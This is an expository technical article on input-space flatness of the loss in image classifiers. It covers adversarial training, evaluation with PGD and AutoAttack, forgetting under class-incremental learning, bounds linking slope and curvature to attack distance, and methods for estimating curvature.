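# Flatness of the loss in input space: how it supports adversarial robustness and why training on new classes erodes it

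## Adversarial training, learning in stages, and two meanings of flatness

A neural network, such as an image classifier, has input-space flatness when its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is, rises slowly and almost in a straight line as inputs near its data change a little. This makes it hard for an attacker to raise the loss much by altering an image slightly. Networks tend to lack this flatness unless they are trained to withstand deliberate tampering. Most research on the subject assumes that the model sees all its training data at once, but many models have to learn new categories later. Cho, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, report that the flatness around the old categories disappears when a model learns new ones.

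That claim connects adversarial robustness and incremental learning, two fields that developed mostly separately. Machine-learning researchers had long used its term, "flatness", to mean something else.

### From an image to a loss

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and returns one score per class. These scores are the logits, z_1 to z_K for K classes, and the model's answer is the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

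p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class y, so L = −log p_y. Suppose a three-class model takes a photograph as input and outputs logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship. Softmax gives cat a probability of about 0.94. The loss is 0.07 if the photograph shows a cat and 3.07 if it shows a dog.

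Training repeatedly computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights θ, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The loss also depends on the pixels, so taking the gradient with respect to them while holding the weights fixed shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss.

### Adversarial examples and training against them

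An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the model misclassifies it. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each colour value in these images runs from 0 to 255, and the usual limit lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8 in either direction. If the values are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the change δ must satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε with ε = 8/255, where the ∞-norm is the largest change to any single value.

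Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main defence its standard form. Adversarial training looks for weights that do well against the worst permitted change to each image:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, and the trainer tries to solve the outer minimization. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the permitted box. Mądry and colleagues started a gradient search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached had very similar heights. They took this as a reason to trust the search. The method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although here it is used to increase the loss.

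One training step goes as follows. Take a pixel value of 100, which the attacker may move anywhere between 92 and 108, and start it at a random point in that range, say 103. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and keep only its sign. If the sign for this pixel is positive, add 2; if it is negative, subtract 2. With a positive sign three times running, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which breaks the limit, so the projection puts it back to 108. Every pixel value in the image moves at the same time by the same rule:

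x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the permitted box. After seven such steps, the number Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the trainer computes the loss on the attacked image with its original label and updates the weights to lower that loss. The weights will have changed by the time the same image is used again, so the trainer computes a new attack from scratch.

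Danskin's theorem guarantees that lowering the loss at the attacked image makes progress on the whole min-max problem if the loss function is smooth and the attack finds an exact maximum. Neural networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so Mądry and colleagues rely on experimental evidence that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

Their CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The 45.8% is its robust accuracy, which can be interpreted only alongside the attack and the limit used. Adversarial training also takes much more computing, because every weight update needs a fresh attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, say it is typically more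 than ten times slower than ordinary training.

Two variants of adversarial training are standard points of comparison. Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES, which adds to the cross-entropy on the clean image a weighted penalty on the gap between the model's predictions for the clean and attacked images. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) introduced MART, which puts its main loss on the attacked image and multiplies a similar penalty by 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the correct class for the clean image. The penalty therefore counts most for images that the model gets wrong before any attack.

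### Why PGD alone is a weak test

When PGD fails to find an adversarial example, there may be none, or PGD may have searched badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two reasons for bad searches. One is the fixed step size, which suits some models and not others. The other lies in the gradient of the cross-entropy:

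∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + (the sum over the other classes i of p_i ∇ₓz_i)

If the model gives the true class a probability very close to 1, every coefficient in this formula is close to 0, and rounding can make the gradient exactly 0, which leaves PGD no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a thousand can put a model in this state without making it any safer, because its decisions stay the same. This is an example of gradient masking, in which the gradients near the data carry no useful information, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. One defence that Croce and Hein tested had 89.48% accuracy under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy, which made the loss look flat around the data, but 0.00% under a wider set of attacks.

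The wider set is AutoAttack, which consists of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, one of them with a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. A third looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The last, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses the model's scores instead of gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. Adversarial training held up rather well. The Mądry model scored 44.04%, 3 points below its reported figure, and a TRADES model scored 53.08%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack. It had more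 than 120 defences when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) drew on it.

PGD is still useful alongside AutoAttack because it is better for measuring how high the loss rises near an image. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) point out in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* that AutoAttack stops as soon as it has fooled the model and does not try to maximize the cross-entropy.

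### Learning classes in stages

All of this assumes a single training set that contains every class. In class-incremental learning, the classes arrive in groups, called tasks. After each task, a single classifier must handle every class so far, without being told which task a test image comes from. Cho and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each. The model might learn aeroplanes and cars first, then birds and cats, and so on until it has to choose among all ten classes.

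Learning in stages typically causes catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses what it learned earlier as it learns something new. This happens with cross-entropy because each training image pushes the logit of its own class up and the logits of all other classes down. The second task contains no aeroplanes, so training on it only pushes the aeroplane logit down, and no term in the loss counteracts this. When Cho and colleagues ran plain adversarial training through the five tasks, the final model classified 18.98% of clean test images correctly, slightly below the 20% it would have scored by getting every image in the last two classes right and all others wrong. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 16.30%.

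The most direct remedy is a rehearsal buffer, a small store of old images that the trainer mixes into each new task. With a buffer of 2,000 images, or 4% of the training set, plain adversarial training in the same experiments reached 52.73% accuracy on clean images and 24.34% under PGD. That is a large gain, but the old classes are still badly outnumbered. If the buffer is split evenly, each of the eight old classes has 250 images by the last task, while each new class has 5,000.

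Distillation needs no old images. The trainer freezes a copy of the model before the new task, shows each new image to both models, and penalises the current one when its outputs for the old classes drift from those of the frozen copy. The frozen copy's aeroplane score for an image of a bird, for example, carries some information about aeroplanes. In the buffer-free experiments of Cho and colleagues, adding the simplest version of distillation to adversarial training did not help (18.98% accuracy on clean images and 16.31% under PGD). A second version uses a separate yes-or-no loss for each class so that learning the new classes doesn't disturb the old logits. It raised clean accuracy to 40.24%, but its accuracy under PGD was 15.85%, slightly below that of the model with no protection against forgetting.

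So a model can recover much of its knowledge of the old classes without becoming any harder to attack. Cho and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the loss has become less flat in input space.

### Two landscapes

A loss depends on the input and on the weights, and it can be flat in one and steep in the other. The smallest possible example has one input x and one weight w. Let the logit of the true class be w·x and the logit of the only other class be 0. The cross-entropy is then

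L(w, x) = log(1 + exp(−w·x))

Take two models, each with an input of its own, such that w·x = 1 in both. They start from the same loss. Then lower either the input or the weight by 0.5:

| | Loss at the start | After lowering x by 0.5 | After lowering w by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.1, x = 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 4.02 |
| w = 10, x = 0.1 | 0.31 | 4.02 | 0.33 |

The first model is flat in input space, so an attacker who can move x by 0.5 barely changes its loss. It is also sharp in weight space, since an equal change to w flips its answer. The second model is flat in weight space but sharp in input space, so the attacker can flip its answer.

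Most writing about "flat minima" concerns the weights. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) gives the usual picture of a wide valley in which the loss stays low when the parameters shift, and *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) traces deliberate searches for such valleys back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1994. The aim is generalisation, meaning good performance on new data, rather than resistance to an attacker who edits pixels. The best weights for the test images differ slightly from the best weights for the training images, and in a wide valley that mismatch raises the loss only a little.

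Researchers do mix the two meanings of flatness, sometimes on purpose. Stutz and colleagues study the flatness of the robust loss in weight space. They find the worst permitted change to each image, shift the weights, find the worst change again, and record how much the loss has gone up. The pixels change throughout, but they are measuring sensitivity to the weights. Cho and colleagues are less careful about the distinction. They measure flatness in input space, but to support the claim that a flat loss landscape helps generalisation and therefore robustness, they cite two works, one of which is about averaging weights.

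Rescaling a network's weights can make the weight-space landscape flatter or sharper without changing the network's predictions. Stutz and colleagues rescaled one adversarially trained network in this way and measured the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, a common measure of weight-space sharpness. It fell from 1990 to 505 with one rescaling and rose to 7936 with another, while robustness stayed the same. Such rescaling does not change the input-space landscape, because the network still computes the same function of the image and so has the same slopes and curvatures around it.

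The loss landscapes over inputs and weights are still related. In the toy model only the product w·x matters, so a 5% change to the input has the same effect as a 5% change to the weight. The attacker's limit breaks this symmetry because it is fixed at 8/255 per pixel, regardless of the size of the weights. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) proves a more general correspondence, under certain assumptions, between regions of changed inputs and regions of changed weights. It then argues from this result that training on altered copies of images can lead to flatter minima. In its experiments, some kinds of alteration produced neither flatter minima nor more robustness.

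## How slope and curvature limit an attacker

An attacker who starts from a correctly classified image has to raise the loss to the level at which the model changes its answer. How far the image must move depends on how much the loss has to rise, how steeply it rises at the image, and how quickly that slope increases further out. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) combines these quantities in a pair of inequalities.

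### The loss near one image

Let r be the change that the attacker makes to the image x. For small r, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss:

L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and its Euclidean length ‖g‖ is the slope. H is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a CIFAR-10 image, H has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, one of each per colour value. rᵀHr measures how much the loss bends along r. Among all r of length 1, it is greatest along the top eigenvector u of H, where it equals the largest eigenvalue ν. In this section, "curvature" means ν.

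To make the model misclassify an image x, an attacker must raise the loss by the margin c = t − L(x), where t is the loss at which the model starts to get the image wrong. A two-class model is right as long as it gives the true class a probability above one half, so for cross-entropy t = log 2, or about 0.69. With more classes, a loss below log 2 still guarantees a correct answer, but the model can also be right at a higher loss if several wrong classes share the remaining probability. The cat photograph in the earlier example has a loss of 0.07, so its margin is about 0.6.

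In this approximation the attacker succeeds once gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr reaches c.

### The shortest successful change

Let r* be the shortest change that reaches the threshold. Theorem 1 of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues states that if neither c nor ν is negative, then

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|gᵀu|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1)

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a change r of length α fools the model. The term gᵀr is at most ‖g‖α, which it reaches when r points along the gradient, and rᵀHr is at most να², which it reaches when r points along u. Therefore

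‖g‖α + ½να² ≥ c

Solving this quadratic inequality for α gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, the attacker can move along u or −u, whichever raises the loss. A step of length α then raises the loss by |gᵀu|α + ½να², which equals c when α is the right-hand side of the theorem. So a successful change of that length exists, and the shortest one can't be longer.

The lower bound is the useful half for a defender, since no shorter change succeeds. These are its values for a margin of 1:

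| | ν near 0 | ν = 1 | ν = 10 | ν = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ‖g‖ near 0 | no limit | 1.41 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| ‖g‖ = 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| ‖g‖ = 3 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

(Cross-entropy with t = log 2 never allows a margin as large as 1, but the pattern is the same for smaller ones.)

Along the middle row, the slope at the image stays the same while the distance the attacker needs falls from 1 to 0.13. In the left-hand column the bound is c/‖g‖, so tripling the slope cuts the distance to a third. At ν = 10, tripling the slope cuts it only from 0.36 to 0.24. At ν = 100 the slope hardly matters. Removing it altogether would raise the bound only from 0.13 to 0.14, because the loss steepens so quickly that the attacker barely needs an initial slope. Input-space flatness therefore has to mean both small slope and small curvature. Curvature starts to matter when νc is comparable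 with ‖g‖².

These comparisons change one quantity of the loss and hold the others fixed. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) restate the theorem for a single logit with a threshold of 0. They offer it as intuition for their experiments and say that they do not rigorously prove that robustness always rises as the curvature of a network's units falls.

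### Why the two bounds nearly meet

The bounds coincide when the gradient points along the top eigenvector, since |gᵀu| then equals ‖g‖. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the alignment |gᵀu|/‖g‖ on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It averaged 0.43 for an ordinarily trained network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on adversarial examples. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions would have an alignment of about 0.02. With c = 1, ‖g‖ = 1 and ν = 10, the lower bound is 0.36, and the upper bound is 0.41 for an alignment of 0.43 and 0.37 for an alignment of 0.90. So the lower bound is close to the distance the attacker needs, as long as the quadratic approximation is good.

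The alignment suits the attacker, who can follow the gradient and find the loss steepening along nearly the same direction. Part of the reason lies in the cross-entropy itself. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Between the kinks that these units create, the logits are linear functions of the input. Take two classes, let the true class's logit exceed the other by w·x + b, and let p be the probability of the true class. Then

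g = −(1 − p)w and H = p(1 − p)wwᵀ

Both lie along w, so the alignment is exactly 1. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) derives the formula for any number of classes. It also proves that when there are many classes and the model is almost certain, the Hessian has essentially one large eigenvalue, with an eigenvector almost parallel to the gradient. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and the measurements above also include some bending at the kinks, so this result explains why the alignment is far above 0.02 but does not predict the values 0.43 or 0.90. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) proves that the input Hessian of a ReLU network has no negative eigenvalues away from the kinks, so the theorem's condition on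 ν holds there.

### From Euclidean length to a limit per pixel

Theorem 1 measures the attacker's change by its Euclidean length, but the usual attacker on CIFAR-10 may shift every colour value by up to ε. The best attack of that kind is easy to find to first order. Each colour value adds g_i·r_i to the loss, and the most it can add is ε|g_i|, which the attacker gets by moving it a full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Over all d colour values the rise is

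ε(|g_1| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁

The relevant slope for this attacker is therefore the L1 norm of the gradient. For a given Euclidean length ‖g‖, the L1 norm ranges from ‖g‖, when only one colour value has a nonzero gradient, to √d·‖g‖, when the gradient has the same magnitude at all d colour values. On CIFAR-10 √d is about 55, so two models with the same Euclidean slope can differ 55-fold in how far this attacker can raise their loss.

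The curvature term is harder to bound tightly. An image that moves by 8/255 in every colour value travels a Euclidean distance of 1.74, so ½ rᵀHr is at most about 1.5ν, and the loss rises by at most 0.031‖g‖₁ + 1.5ν. For a margin of 0.6, this bound guarantees safety only if ν is below 0.4, even when the slope is zero. The bound is pessimistic because the attacker could reach the full 1.5ν only if all entries of the top eigenvector had the same magnitude.

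### Are networks too linear or too curved?

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the one-step version of this attack, the fast gradient sign method. They seemed to draw the opposite lesson, arguing that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues cite that claim but reply that linearity of the loss near the data is good for robustness.

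Goodfellow and colleagues start with a linear score w·x that has n inputs and weights of average size m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn, so for a fixed ε the effect grows in proportion to n. If a score depends on all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image through weights of size 0.05, shifting each value by 8/255 changes the score by 4.8 when every shift matches the sign of its weight, and typically by about 0.09 when the signs are random. If deep networks behave roughly like this, a single step along the sign of the gradient should be enough to fool them, and it often was. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.25 per pixel produced an error rate of 99.9% in a linear classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network.

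Theorem 1 is consistent with both positions. When ν is 0, the attacker needs a distance of c/‖g‖, which is short if the slope is large, as it is in the argument about εmn. At a given slope, bending makes the network easier to attack. The two groups also mean linearity over different regions. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that a linear model cannot be constant near each training point and still give different points different outputs, whereas a deep network can at least represent such a function. That function is flat near each image, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recommend, and bends a great deal away from the data.

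Linearity alone doesn't make a model vulnerable either. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports Tanay and Griffin's objection that some classes have no adversarial examples even under a linear classifier. It also reports later work by Krotov and Hopfield that again supports the role of linearity. If c/‖g‖ is the right measure, the objection is unsurprising, because a linear classifier with a large margin and a small slope is hard to attack.

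How linear ordinary networks are at the scale of an attack remains an empirical question. Theory favours Goodfellow's side for networks with random weights, but these are untrained. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one gradient step of length about 1 flips the sign of the output, although the input has length √d. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed that paper's limit on network width and extended the result to more layers. Their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient.

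The loss of a trained network bends enough to help an attacker. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced paths through trained networks' input space from test images towards their one-step adversarial examples. These paths left the linear piece they started on and crossed more pieces than paths in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation of adversarial examples, which is too strong, because the loss can stay close to a straight line across many kinks if the slope changes little at each. If the loss were exactly linear, one gradient-sign step would be the best possible attack and further steps would gain nothing. But when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 4/255, one step reduced its accuracy to 38.0% and 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 0.2%. The slope accounted for much of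 the damage, and the rest depended on the bending.

### How far to trust the quadratic approximation

Theorem 1 assumes that one gradient and one Hessian, both taken at the image, describe the loss all the way to the threshold. The one-input model from the previous section, with loss log(1 + exp(−w·x)), makes this easy to check, because its decision boundary is at x = 0 and the true distance is just x. With w = 10:

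| | Slope only, c/‖g‖ | Theorem 1 | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.103 | 0.1 |
| x = 1 | about 1,500 | 17.4 | 1 |

For x = 0.1 the theorem is nearly right, though its "lower bound" is slightly above the true distance because the loss bends more sharply on the way to the boundary. For x = 1 it is off by a factor of 17. The model gives the true class a probability of 0.99995 there, so the cross-entropy is almost zero and almost flat, and neither the slope nor the curvature at the image reflects the rise farther away. The same saturation makes PGD fail when a model's logits are scaled up.

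A similar effect may explain a result from Yao and colleagues, who trained one network design on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes (the number of images used for each weight update). Going from batches of 16 to batches of 512 halved both the average slope on test images (from 20.4 to 10.4) and the largest input eigenvalue (from 201 to 100). Accuracy under a one-step attack with a limit of 0.02 per pixel fell from 30.4% to 12.9%, although Theorem 1 would suggest a more robust model. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Greater confidence could produce this pattern, because it lowers both slope and curvature without moving the decision boundary. Yao and colleagues themselves connect the lower robustness with sharper minima in weight space.

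One remedy is to leave out the softmax and work with the margin between logits, meaning the true class's logit minus the highest other one, with a threshold of 0. In the one-input model this gives exactly the right answer for both values of x. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, use this margin and also drop the quadratic assumption. They take a ball of radius R around the image and let K be the largest norm of the Hessian anywhere inside it. Then every successful change has a length of at least

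min{ R, c / (‖g‖ + ½RK) }

and the defender may choose the R that makes this largest. If c and ‖g‖ are 1 and K is 10 at every radius, the best choice gives 0.36, the same value as Theorem 1. The result also holds for a limit per pixel, with the L1 norm as the slope and a matching norm for the Hessian. The difficulty is K. Finding the worst curvature in a whole ball is expensive, and in their training method Mustafa and colleagues substitute the curvature at the image itself, which brings the quadratic assumption back in.

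The theorem of Mustafa and colleagues also requires a smooth network, and ReLU networks are not smooth. The second derivatives of their logits are zero between kinks and undefined at the kinks, so the computed curvature can be 0 even if the slope changes sharply a short distance away. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) gives a bound that doesn't use second derivatives. The loss rises by at most the first-order term plus the largest error of the linear prediction anywhere within the attacker's limit. For CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, that error was on the order of 0.1 when adversarial training used four or more gradient steps per attack, and on the order of 10 when it used one or two. An image's margin in cross-entropy is at most 0.69, so if the error is 10, the gradient at the image is useless for judging whether the image is safe.

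How much slope and curvature each contribute in real networks is a matter for experiment. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, separated them by dividing the size of the Hessian by the slope, because any model with small gradients tends to have a small Hessian too. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with penalties on curvature, on slope or on both, and attacked them with PGD under a Euclidean limit:

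| Training | Average slope | Average size of Hessian | Accuracy at length 0.1 | Accuracy at length 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Curvature penalty | 22.0 | 1,144 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Slope penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Both penalties | 9.9 | 154 | 63.4% | 42.7% |

Cutting the Hessian to a fifth while the slope stayed high gained about two points. The slope penalty gained more than twenty, but it also reduced the Hessian, as expected from the two-class formulas above, where w appears in both derivatives. The last two rows come closest to the theorem's case, because curvature changes while the slope stays nearly constant. The gain between them is 2.3 points for the shorter attack and 4.6 for the longer one. It should grow with attack length, since the curvature term in the expansion grows with the square of the distance. The gain is still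 modest for a fivefold reduction, because these networks were vulnerable mainly through their steep slope.

### No protection without a margin

The loss can also be flat because the model has stopped distinguishing between classes. If a model gives each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of one tenth for every image, the slope and curvature of its loss are zero everywhere, but it is no better than guessing.

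Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, give sufficient conditions for robustness as a large gap between the loss and its threshold, a small gradient, and a small error in the linear prediction. When the gap is zero or negative, their bound on the attacker's distance is zero. They point out that shrinking the gradient and the gap together achieves nothing. Likewise, when the loss in Theorem 1 is the difference between two scores, dividing every score by ten also divides c, ‖g‖ and ν by ten and leaves the bound unchanged. Slopes and curvatures from two models are therefore hard to compare unless the margins are also known.

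This matters for a model that learns classes in stages, because an old image can become easier to attack either when the loss around it becomes steeper or more curved, or when new classes shrink its margin. Once the margin is gone, the model misclassifies the clean image, so no attack is needed and restoring flatness would not help. In the buffer-free run of plain adversarial training by Cho and colleagues, the final model had lost its margin on nearly all the old classes.

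## How flatness is measured

Margin, slope and curvature must be measured separately to tell whether the margin has shrunk, the slope has risen or the curvature has grown. Measuring the margin requires only the loss at the image, and measuring the slope requires one gradient. Curvature is harder to measure because the matrix that describes it is too big to compute for more than a few images, and the usual approximations can give very different values for the same network. Slope and curvature also change when only the network's confidence in its answer changes, which makes it harder to compare a model before and after it learns new classes.

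### The slope at one image

To measure the slope, researchers hold the weights fixed, feed in an image with its true label, and run backpropagation (the procedure that computes gradients during training) all the way back to the pixels. For a CIFAR-10 image this gives 3,072 derivatives, one per colour value. Their Euclidean length is the usual measure of slope. The sum of their absolute values, the L1 norm, is relevant when an attacker can change each pixel by only a limited amount. Each gradient requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, so averaging the slope over all 10,000 test images takes about a fifth as much computation as one training epoch.

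Measured flatness depends on the scale of the pixel values. If one group stores colour values from 0 to 1 and another stores them from 0 to 255, the second group gets a slope 255 times smaller and a curvature 65,025 times smaller for the same network. Slopes and curvatures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers scale their images the same way.

### Curvature without the full Hessian

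The input Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million. Computing it column by column takes more than 3,000 gradients per image and more than 30 million for the test set. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for larger networks, the Hessian has 22.7 billion entries and would take up about 90 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

Most methods never build this matrix. They only compute its product with a chosen vector z, using the fact that the Hessian is the rate at which the gradient changes:

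Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h

Estimating the curvature of the loss along one direction takes two gradients, one at the image and one a small step away. Each further direction takes only one more, because the gradient at the image stays the same. Mustafa and colleagues use an exact method that differentiates through the gradient computation itself, which takes computation of the same order as backpropagation.

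### How far to step

If z has length 1, the formula compares the gradients at two points a distance h apart. As h goes to zero, the estimate approaches the exact second derivative, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that this limit is the wrong quantity to measure when studying attacks. A ReLU network's logits are linear between kinks, so the exact Hessian of the loss contains only the curvature that the softmax adds. It omits the changes in slope that occur when an attacker moves the image across several kinks.

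Suppose that along some line the loss rises with a slope of 1 up to a distance of 0.5 from the image, where there is a kink, and with a slope of 5 after that. At a distance of 1 it has risen by 3. The second derivative at the image is zero. The finite-difference estimate depends on the step, and so does the rise that a quadratic approximation predicts from it:

| Step h | Estimated curvature | Predicted rise at distance 1 |
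|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

The estimate works best here when the step matches the distance the attacker can travel. It is exactly right at h = 1 only because the kink lies halfway. A shorter step misses the kink, and a longer one spreads the same change of slope over a greater distance. Very short steps also increase rounding error, because the calculation subtracts two nearly equal gradients and divides by a small number.

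Interpreting a value of h requires knowing the scale of the pixels and the length of z. In the training method that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built on this estimate, h is 1.5 and z is a vector of length 1 along the signs of the gradient. They give the range of their pixel values as 0 to 255. On that scale, the step would move each colour value by only 0.03, while an attacker may move it by up to 8. On a scale from 0 to 1, the step would move each value by 6.9/255, close to the attacker's limit of 8/255. This fits much better with their stated aim of capturing larger-scale changes. If z is a vector of 3,072 independent Gaussian numbers, its length is about 55, so the same h produces a step about 55 times as long.

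Srinivas and colleagues instead smooth out the kinks by replacing the ReLU with the softplus function log(1 + exp(βx))/β, which approaches the ReLU as β grows. They set β to 1,000 in their ordinary network, so the second derivative of the softplus is 250 at x = 0, where the ReLU has its kink, and almost zero at x = ±0.01. The exact Hessian then exists everywhere, but its size at an image can depend on how close the image is to a former kink.

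### Which direction to probe

A single product Hz can miss all the curvature. If an image has two pixels and the Hessian is H = diag(10, 0), the loss curves strongly along the first pixel and not at all along the second. Hz then has length 10 for z = (1, 0) but is zero for z = (0, 1), which makes the loss look linear.

Random directions give worse estimates of the largest eigenvalue as the number of pixels grows. If the Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has one eigenvalue of 10 and 3,071 of zero, multiplying it by a random unit vector typically gives a vector of length 0.18. The gradient is a better direction, but its alignment with the top eigenvector varies between networks. With the alignments from the previous section, 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, the same eigenvalue of 10 would produce readings of 4.3 and 9.0. Measuring along the gradient could therefore make the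 more robust network look about twice as curved even if its largest eigenvalue had not changed.

The Frobenius norm covers all directions at once. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of H, which is also the sum of its squared eigenvalues, and it has a convenient formula:

‖H‖_F² = the average of ‖Hz‖² over random z with independent standard Gaussian entries

For diag(10, 0), the product is (10z₁, 0) and its squared length is 100z₁². Since z₁² averages 1, the squared length averages 100, so the norm is 10. A single draw is unreliable because z₁² varies widely. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues average 100 draws, which leaves a typical error of about 7% in the norm when one eigenvalue dominates.

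The Frobenius norm can still be a misleading measure of robustness to attack. A Hessian with 3,072 eigenvalues of 0.2 has a norm of 11.1, which is higher than that of a Hessian with a single eigenvalue of 10 and the rest zero, although the loss curves far more in the worst direction of the second. The norm also squares the eigenvalues, which discards their signs, so downward curvature counts as much as upward curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted all 3,072 eigenvalues, averaged over 100 test images, and found only a few large ones, so in their networks the norm should mostly reflect the directions of highest curvature.

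Power iteration estimates the eigenvalue of H with the largest absolute value. It starts with a random unit vector v, computes Hv, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the component along the top eigenvector more than any other, so v turns towards that eigenvector and vᵀHv approaches its eigenvalue. If the two largest eigenvalues are 10 and 8, the component along the second eigenvector shrinks by a fifth relative to the first in each round and is negligible after 50 rounds. If they are 10 and 9.9, v may still be a mixture of both directions by then, though the eigenvalue estimate will be nearly right. The result can be negative: for diag(5, −8) the method returns −8, whereas the ν in Theorem 1 is 5.

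*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) uses 50 rounds of power iteration and the same Gaussian average for the Frobenius norm, but takes derivatives with respect to the weights. The same names and formulas can therefore refer to flatness in either input space or weight space.

Lanczos iteration uses the same products more efficiently. It keeps every vector it produces and finds the best estimates of the most positive and most negative eigenvalues within the space those vectors span. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) applies it to activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations. That vector has 3,584 or 4,096 entries, about as many as a CIFAR-10 image has colour values, and 40 iterations are enough. The paper uses central differences, which divide the difference between the gradients at x + hz and x − hz by 2h. They are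 more accurate on smooth functions, but in the kinked example above they give a curvature of 2 at h = 1 instead of 4, because the slope changes on only one side of the image.

The savings over the full matrix are large. For one CIFAR-10 image, the approximate costs are:

| Measure | Gradients needed |
|---|---|
| Slope | 1 |
| Bending along one direction | 2 |
| Largest eigenvalue, 40 Lanczos iterations with central differences | 80 |
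| Largest eigenvalue, 50 rounds of power iteration | 51 |
| Frobenius norm, 100 draws | 101 |
| Full Hessian | 3,073 |

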